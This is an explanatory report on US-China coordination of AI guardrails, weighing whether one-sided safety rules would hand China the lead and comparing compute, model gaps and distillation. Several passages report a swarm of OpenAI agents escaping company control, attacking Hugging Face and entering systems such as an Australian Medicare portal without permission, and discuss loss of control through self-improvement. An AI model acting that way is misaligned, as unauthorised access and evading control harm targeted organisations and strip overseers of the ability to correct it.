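# US-China coordination on AI guardrails, and whether one-sided safety rules hand the rival an advantage

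## What are AI guardrails, and what would it mean for two rival countries to coordinate them?

An AI guardrail is any rule or agreed practice meant to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. Examples include a duty to test a model before selling it, a ban on letting software fire a weapon by itself, and a cap on how fast models may advance. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, so guardrails matter most in these two countries. If the two governments coordinated, each would choose at least some of its guardrails with the other in mind. One government might promise a rule in exchange for a matching promise, or only warn the other when something has gone wrong.

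The two governments are also openly competitors. On SI.gov, under the title *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the Trump administration declares that the country is in a race and intends to win it. Opponents of binding safety rules in both countries warn that such rules would let the other side get ahead. The strength of that warning depends heavily on the guardrail in question, but much of the public argument treats all guardrails as the same.

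### The technology and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a long series of steps on a computer. A model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so any law about frontier AI needs a threshold that somebody keeps up to date.

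A model is a very large file of numbers, which developers call its weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. The finished file contains nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so companies that sell access over the internet guard the file closely. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by stripping out its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

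Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes much more compute. Governments trying to control AI have tended to start with chips, partly because a large data centre is visible in satellite photographs, while a file of model weights can cross a border in hours. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the dispute was still unresolved when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

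As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia designs many of the chips they use. Executives from all six companies signed a document alongside President Trump, which he posted in September, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In China, the best-known developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Because these developers are all companies rather than government ministries, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would reach the people who train models only through each country's own laws or informal government pressure.

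### What "super intelligence" means in American documents

Recent US government texts on this subject may use either of two terms for AI, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order uses the definition already in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The new term therefore covers the same systems as the old one, including simple ones such as spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the immediate change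 as linguistic.

Outside the US executive branch, "superintelligence", usually one word, is an older term for AI that goes beyond human ability in almost every field, which does not yet exist. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both vocabularies on the websites of the same departments. This overlap can cause misunderstandings about policy. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December 2026, he presumably meant the superhuman kind, but under the administration's definition the ban would also cover spam filters.

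The Chinese government still uses the term "AI" rather than Trump's term, "SI". After the September 2026 summit in Washington, both governments announced the same communication channel, but the White House said it was for "SI incidents" and China's State Council said it was for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to use "SI", which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese text.

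### The dangers

The most immediate danger is misuse. A capable model can help an attacker find holes in software, and it might help a person with little training make a pathogen. Loss of control is a more speculative worry. Developers may build systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can reliably correct or switch off. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors (quoted in Giella). Armed forces that hand decisions to software also risk accidents, since a false alarm could trigger a response before any officer has looked at it. All these harms can cross borders. Epidemics spread between countries, malicious code spreads through networks that both countries use, a system that had escaped its developer could copy itself to servers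 anywhere, and an accidental clash between the American and Chinese militaries would have victims on both sides. Each country therefore has a stake in how carefully the other's laboratories work. Other harms are mostly domestic. If a hospital or a power company relies on a faulty model, the harm falls on its own patients or customers, so a country that guards against this gets most of the benefit itself, whatever its rival does.

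### Four kinds of guardrail and what each costs

Under light rules, developers test their models, disclose information or report incidents, but can develop new models as fast as they like. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages, but does not require, developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's legislature had gone further in 2025 by passing SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.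 Rules like these take up staff time, reduce secrecy and may delay a release by a month, but the developer can train its next model during that month.

Limits on use restrict what people may do with a model without changing the model itself. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This limit places no burden on the laboratories, but the armed forces lose seconds if an opponent's automated system reacts faster than a human can. How much time they lose depends on what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer approves each strike or, arguably, only that an officer switched the system on that morning.

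Incident warnings are messages from one government to another about an AI system that has done, or may be about to do, something dangerous. American officials could, for example, use the channel from the September summit to tell Beijing that a runaway commercial program, and no US agency, is behind an attack on Chinese computers. Economic officials from the two countries had discussed early warnings of this sort before the summit, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither the threshold for using the channel nor the content of the notices is clear. Sending a warning doesn't slow anyone's research, but it does reveal information about the failure and how the sender detected it, which governments dislike sharing.

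Pacing rules deliberately slow or pause the advance of frontier AI. Sanders proposed one when he asked Congress for a pause on advanced AI as well as the ban. A legislature could also cap the compute a developer may use for a single training run, or require a fixed interval between generations of models. A country under a pacing rule gives up progress, along with whatever medical, commercial and military uses would have come of it. If its rival carries on, the country may also lose part of its lead.

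These measures would reduce the leading country's advantage by very different amounts, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the country that is behind needs eight months to match the leader's best model. A hotline would not shorten that gap. Neither would a 30-day testing window before release, so long as development continues in the meantime, though the follower's products would get an extra month on the market against older competition. A six-month pause that the follower ignores could shorten the gap by as much as six months, but by less if the follower had been getting much of its progress by copying the leader, because there would be less to copy. So the objection that "safety rules would hand China the lead" is serious for the pause and rather weak for the hotline.

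These categories can overlap. A testing duty becomes a pacing rule if the developer must stop work until the model passes, or if the tests take long enough to delay the next generation of models. In the drafts of the June order, 90 days was closer to a pacing rule than 30, at least for a company that expects to release several models a year.

### Restraint by one country, by two, or by all

Restraint is unilateral when one country adopts guardrails without a matching commitment from its rival, and mutual when both countries adopt them, each on condition that the other does too. If Washington and Beijing passed similar testing laws for domestic reasons, without that condition, each would still be acting unilaterally, and neither would have grounds to complain if the other repealed its law.

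Some guardrails make sense in only one of these forms. An incident warning system between the two countries, such as a hotline, is useful only if both take part. A government can require human control of its own weapons, or tests of its own companies' models, without the other's agreement. It can also adopt a pacing rule alone, and this is where the fear of handing the rival the lead is most obviously plausible.

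A global compact would be an agreement on AI open to all or most states. It would include the countries that make the chips and host the data centres, as well as those that only use the models but would also suffer in a disaster. As of late 2026, the United States opposes such a compact. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to the Wiley alert. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged safety coordination between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can oppose a global compact and still accept a deal between two countries, and Trump had by then already accepted the incident channel.

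### Treaties, promises and channels for talking

Agreements between governments also differ in how strongly they bind the parties. A binding treaty creates obligations in international law. The standard Cold War example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. A country can still leave a treaty, as the United States left that one in 2019, but doing so takes a formal, public act.

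A political commitment is a promise between leaders that has no legal force. The November understanding about humans and military decisions, as Bessent described it, is an example. Leaders can make such a promise quickly because no legislature has to ratify it, but a successor can drop it just as quickly. It holds because breaking it would be embarrassing and because officials and military officers form habits while it lasts.

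A channel for talking commits the two sides to even less. In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", agreeing that their officials would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and hold the next exchange by November. Neither government promised to change anything about its models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) still argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), CBS News reported that analysts thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

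Agreements that demand more of states tend to be more binding, although two states could sign a solemn treaty that requires almost nothing of either. A hotline needs only modest goodwill because a government risks little by using it. But a government that halts its best laboratories in return for a rival's promise loses a great deal if the promise is false, so it will want law and inspectors before it agrees.

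## Who argues that safety rules would hand China the lead, and what does the argument assume?

In late 2026, the best-known people arguing that safety rules would hand China the lead are President Trump and David Sacks, the Silicon Valley investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy. They made the argument most publicly that September, when the heads of four leading American AI developers backed a coordinated slowdown and Trump refused. The company heads did not dismiss the worry about China, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, built it around that worry, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested.

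### How the argument took hold

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. He wanted American companies free to build as fast as they could. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that he expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which a lead of even months could become a decisive military advantage. But he wanted a large American lead partly so that the laboratories could use some of that time for safety work.

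Trump made the argument federal policy. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and that six months later his administration published "America's AI Action Plan", which called for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny. His allies in Congress also tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that differing state rules would hold back American companies.

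The AI labs made this argument too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost access to copyrighted material. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). For years, then, the people now asking for a slowdown helped persuade Washington that it couldn't risk one.

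### What the employees and the company heads asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who had helped write Trump's Action Plan, said when he signed that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

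The open letter had 1,224 signatories the day after publication, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) put it at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. According to an early tally that thezvi reprinted, about 10 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. The signatories were a small minority at all three companies, but they included senior figures such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

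A week before the letter, news broke that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had escaped the company's control and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called this kind of behaviour a warning shot.

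On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors since about that summer. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders to confirm it.

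Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that those governments' compliance could be verified. In the previous section's terms, these steps are a light rule that one company could adopt alone, a pacing rule for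 the democracies, and then mutual restraint.

He also argued that the democracies could slow by no more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Other AI leaders agreed with Amodei within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns xAI) wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Three days later, Leicht and Singer noted that the industry had not settled what "paced" development would mean. It might be a limit on what models can do, or on the share of compute used to build new ones.

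### The refusal

Sacks, who had spent the day promoting the view that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, answered that same night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning getting the state to write rules that protect the companies it is supposed to control.

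When reporters asked Trump about the proposal on Sunday, he said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said "we can put guardrails" but did not name any, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On Monday, in a phone call to a conference in Los Angeles, he told Jensen Huang that the whole thing was a hoax. Huang, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks, is the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

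Sacks's position does not explain why a voluntary slowdown would be acceptable if a legally required one would not. If China would catch up while American laboratories slowed down, it would do so whether they were following a law or their own consciences. Yet on Sunday he told them that he supported their "decision to be responsible" if their unreleased models frightened them, though he may not have expected them to act on it. He could reply that a company can reverse its own decision overnight, while a law may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. That is a fair objection to laws, but it is separate from the argument about China.

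The dispute ended for now on 29 September, when six companies, including Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

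### Five premises

Politicians usually compress the argument into a sentence. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The country that wins the race gains a lasting, decisive advantage.
2. Safety rules slow the country that adopts them.
3. The rival would not slow down too.
4. The lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
5. Losing the lead is worse than the risks that the rules reduce.

Amodei accepts most of these premises. He thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster, and he doubts that Beijing would slow down without a deal both sides could check. He disagrees with Trump mainly over premise 4, since he believes the American lead is large enough that the US could give up part of it.

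The legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects much more of the argument. In his 2025 essay, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight and winning the race. He thinks deregulation will not bring the durable technological lead, faster innovation or greater security that its supporters expect. He points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and that emission standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. He expects deregulation to make the country less secure, first by giving adversaries better tools for information warfare, later by enabling more people to make biological weapons, and in the end by leading somebody to deploy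 a system that nobody can control.

His promise about innovation restates premise 2, and the evidence on it belongs with the costs of particular rules. The other two promises closely match premises 1 and 5.

### Would the winner gain a lasting, decisive advantage?

The best case for premise 1 is that a lead will matter more once AI does most of the research. Until recently, it has meant a few months with a better product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is six months ahead when its models triple the speed of its research, and its rival gets the same speedup six months later. The gap is still six months, but in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eighteen. If it can use that period to do something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centres, a short lead is enough. Amodei likewise argues that China, if it led, could dominate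 the democracies by force, for instance with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but asks what the lead would be in. The United States might have the best model for hard mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a high score on a model test does not provide. Bauschard argues that what would matter is a specific gap that one side can exploit and the other cannot close, such as cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. That seems right, and it suggests that premise 1 is stronger for cyberattacks than for drones, because software can spread without a factory to produce it.

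The word "lasting" is harder to defend. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" so long as China can steal model weights or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. Abiri's figures also suggest that the lead is short-lived, although they date from early 2025 and compare test scores rather than what either country could do with its models. A gap that closes within months weakens the case for giving up safety to gain a permanent advantage. But it also means the lead is small, as premise 4 requires, so an opponent of safety rules could use the same figures to argue that America has no time to spare.

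The strong form of premise 1 therefore depends mostly on a forecast about AI that improves itself. Amodei and others report that AI has begun to do this, so the forecast is no longer fanciful, but nobody has shown that a lead of a few months would turn into permanent control over a nuclear-armed rival. A weaker version, that the leader gains a useful but temporary economic and military edge, is much easier to believe. But the weaker version makes premise 5 harder to defend, because a temporary edge justifies less risk than a permanent one.

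### Is losing the lead worse than the risks?

Premise 5 is a comparison, which another set of invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent but raise the chance that China ends up ahead from 20 percent to 25 percent. The rule is then worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. People who have human extinction in mind will say it obviously would be, while people comparing an expensive computer outage with permanent Chinese military domination will say it wouldn't. A light rule, such as a 30-day test before release, would hardly change the chance of a Chinese lead, so even a small gain in safety would justify it.

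The best argument for premise 5 is that a Chinese lead might bring both disasters. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they succeeded safely, an authoritarian state would control the resulting systems. On this view, a slowdown at home would lose part of its safety benefit because less careful developers abroad would have the most advanced and dangerous systems. Trump made a looser version of the point in Ireland when he suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

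Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control, then imagining the same systems as obedient weapons when he turns to China. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who mentions both outcomes in the passage Bauschard quotes. The objection applies better to people who worry only about who wins. AI that rapidly improves itself is what would make a short lead decisive, and it is also what its developers most fear losing control of. So the more strongly someone believes premise 1, the more dangerous they should think the race is for the winner too, and the harder it is for them to dismiss the risks in premise 5.

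A large lead, or the appearance of being close to one, may itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

The risk of losing control of AI has become less hypothetical since the summer of 2026. Parrack lists places that OpenAI's agents got into without permission, including a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and notes that the company has notified more than 100 organisations. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The incidents are therefore good evidence that developers cannot fully control their current systems, but much weaker evidence about how bad a future failure would be. Amodei believes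 that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers an extra year or two to work on safety before models reach critical levels of capability, but this is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

Even the Trump administration does not treat premise 5 as absolute. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get round the safeguards against hacking, according to Garekar. They used export controls because they had no AI safety law to rely on. Officials evidently thought that some risks were worse than some delay. But holding back a product for two weeks gives up far less of the lead than slowing research would, so we can't infer from this episode how they would judge a pacing rule.

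### Do slowdown proposals protect the companies that make them?

Many opponents of the slowdown attack the motives of the people proposing it. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that they were purely altruistic, since they would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, imagines drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market, and suggests that safety tests could keep out open-weight models in the same way. Many supporters of regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and asks why the industry should police itself.

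The charge that safety rules would entrench the leading companies conflicts with Trump's own complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that it tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, and that whether regulation protects the powerful depends on its content, Fortune (2026) reported in August. He has also said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though he wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. That crackdown would help Anthropic commercially and slow Chinese competitors, so his motive is hard to infer from the policy.

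A company can profit from a proposal that is also correct, so none of this settles whether a slowdown would hand China the lead. The suspicion is more useful for deciding how to draft the rules. An antitrust waiver that lets the three or four largest developers agree on how fast to go could easily protect them from newcomers. A duty that applies only above a very high level of compute, with evaluators the companies do not choose, would be much harder to abuse.

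### What the other premises turn on

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are more factual, and fairly specific questions lie behind them.

Whether a rule slows the country that adopts it (premise 2) depends on what the leading laboratories already do. If they already run the tests that a law would require, the law barely slows them, though it also adds little safety except at less careful companies. The effect also depends on whether a developer could escape the rule by moving abroad. That would depend on where else anyone could build and power a very large data centre, and on whether American law would still apply to a company that had left. Some rules would even help the leader stay ahead. Limits on publishing research or sharing model weights, and stricter security at the laboratories, would probably slow the follower more than the leader.

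Premise 3 depends on how Beijing would respond to American restraint, and on whether an offer of mutual restraint would change that response. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", but Leicht and Singer think this stance may shift if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describes Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown rather than flatly opposed. If both countries slowed down together, most of the original objection would disappear.

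Assessing premise 4 requires estimates of the American lead in months and of how much Chinese developers learn from American papers, products and leaks, because a slowdown shrinks the lead less when the follower relies on copying. China's supply of advanced chips also matters because it limits how fast Chinese laboratories could advance on their own. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that opponents of pacing misjudge China's capabilities; the title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Parrack thinks these opponents also measure the wrong thing, because the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a research lead of a few months.

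## How far ahead is the United States, and what keeps China close behind?

In late 2026 the United States has roughly seven to ten times as much AI compute as China. Its best public models are three to nine months ahead, depending on the estimate. China may already be ahead in using AI in factories and machines. A safety rule that delayed American companies' model development by a month would shorten their lead in models but would not reduce the American stock of chips.

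### Compute

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a September news report that draws on the Indian agency PTI. Parrack estimated the American advantage at nine times in October, and Dan Wang put it at roughly seven times in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The chips are hard to count because some Chinese companies rent American ones in other countries' data centres and others use smuggled ones, so the ratio depends partly on whether an estimate includes them.

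The national ratio also overstates the advantage of any single American company, because several companies share the American total. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, since many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster when the two laboratories' models are equally capable.

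*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog essay, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Either Chinese developers use their chips unusually well, which the essay treats as unlikely, or they are getting help from elsewhere.

### Models

In the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated how long after a publicly available proprietary model each major open-weight model reached the same score on a combined benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

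Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 had been 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, so the best model available to download is currently Chinese.

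Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models. If American labs hold back finished models for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lead is longer than 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group with its own combined index, finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, a gap about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The American lead looked nearly gone in October but much larger by December, so a single comparison can mislead badly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other American flagships at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).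 New American releases probably explain most of that change, although Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in this index between versions.

Most tests also use public questions, which developers can train for, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Its data are older than Raschka's, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but public tests probably still understate the gap. This may explain why people who rely less on test scores tend to give larger numbers. Wang says six to nine months. David Sacks gave the same range in June, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and offered it as a reason not to regulate. But a nine-month lead leaves more room for a delay than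 a three-month lead, so the larger figure helps his opponents' case.

### Practical use

It is harder to say who is ahead in using AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that China leads in industrial and humanoid robots, batteries and power generation, and that it is on track to account for about 45 percent of global manufacturing value added in 2030. This evidence shows that China can build many machines for AI to run, but not how many Chinese factories already use AI or how well it works there.

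China's strategy seems to favour putting AI to use over setting performance records. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to government policy and to constraints on the industry. Astral Codex Ten calls the strategy "fast follow", which means staying a tolerable distance behind in chips and models while putting slightly worse AI into drones, robots and factories sooner than the Americans do. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, thinks wide deployment may matter more for the rest of Asia than who has the smartest new model.

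Adoption abroad is easier to document. Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June all build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer picks, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the text in late 2024. By mid-2026 they had roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can switch models easily and notice the price, and these figures exclude the many people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

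American companies have the same reasons to adopt Chinese models as everyone else. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 through Moonshot's own service, and a company that runs the downloaded weights can keep its data in house. Nobody can cut off its access, which became a selling point in June, when US government restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to pull both models for all users. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers to use open-weight models so that they control their own fate. Moonshot or Alibaba may earn nothing when an American business runs a downloaded Chinese model, but that business can carry on as before if a domestic safety rule delays the next American model. American developers would then lose some customers, even if the country lost little technology.

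### How Chinese developers keep up

China stays close largely because it has skilled researchers and engineers. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China produces more top-tier AI researchers than any other country, and that companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. Ideas also travel openly, since researchers in both countries read each other's papers and developers of open-weight models publish a working example along with the weights. Astral Codex Ten judges that most advances in either country soon reach the other.

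Hiring spreads methods too, since people who change jobs take their experience with them. The United States has mostly gained from this. More than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working there trained abroad, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser. Wang says American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and more compute. If those researchers went home, whether for family, for money or because Washington had made them unwelcome, China would gain their experience.

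Distillation is more contentious. A developer first gets access to a stronger model, usually through ordinary accounts. It sends the model many questions and tasks, chosen to cover the skills it wants, and saves the answers, including the working where the model shows it. After discarding the bad answers, it trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's computers. The weaker model learns from worked examples, which takes far less compute than working out the solutions by trial and error. Companies routinely do this with their own models. AInauten's *Why A.I. Distillation Has Become a Hot Topic* notes that distillation can also weaken export controls, because rivals can acquire capabilities through the product even when the chips are not exported.

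American companies allege that their Chinese competitors distill their models without permission on a large scale. Anthropic has written that Chinese laboratories come close to American models only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it sells competing models and has asked the government to act against distillation. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, counters that the companies' own figures show "very modest access" to their models. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a fairly small set of well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot. But modest access is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories keep up only for the reasons Anthropic gives. Sheehan, who does not sell a model, also says that Chinese developers rely on distillation,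 and he attributes this to their shortage of compute.

There is more evidence that a state could steal a frontier model than that any state has done so. Citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, Parrack says that frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need help to do so. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model at once, whereas distillation takes weeks and produces an imperfect imitation. If a government had secretly stolen a model's weights, the public might not know.

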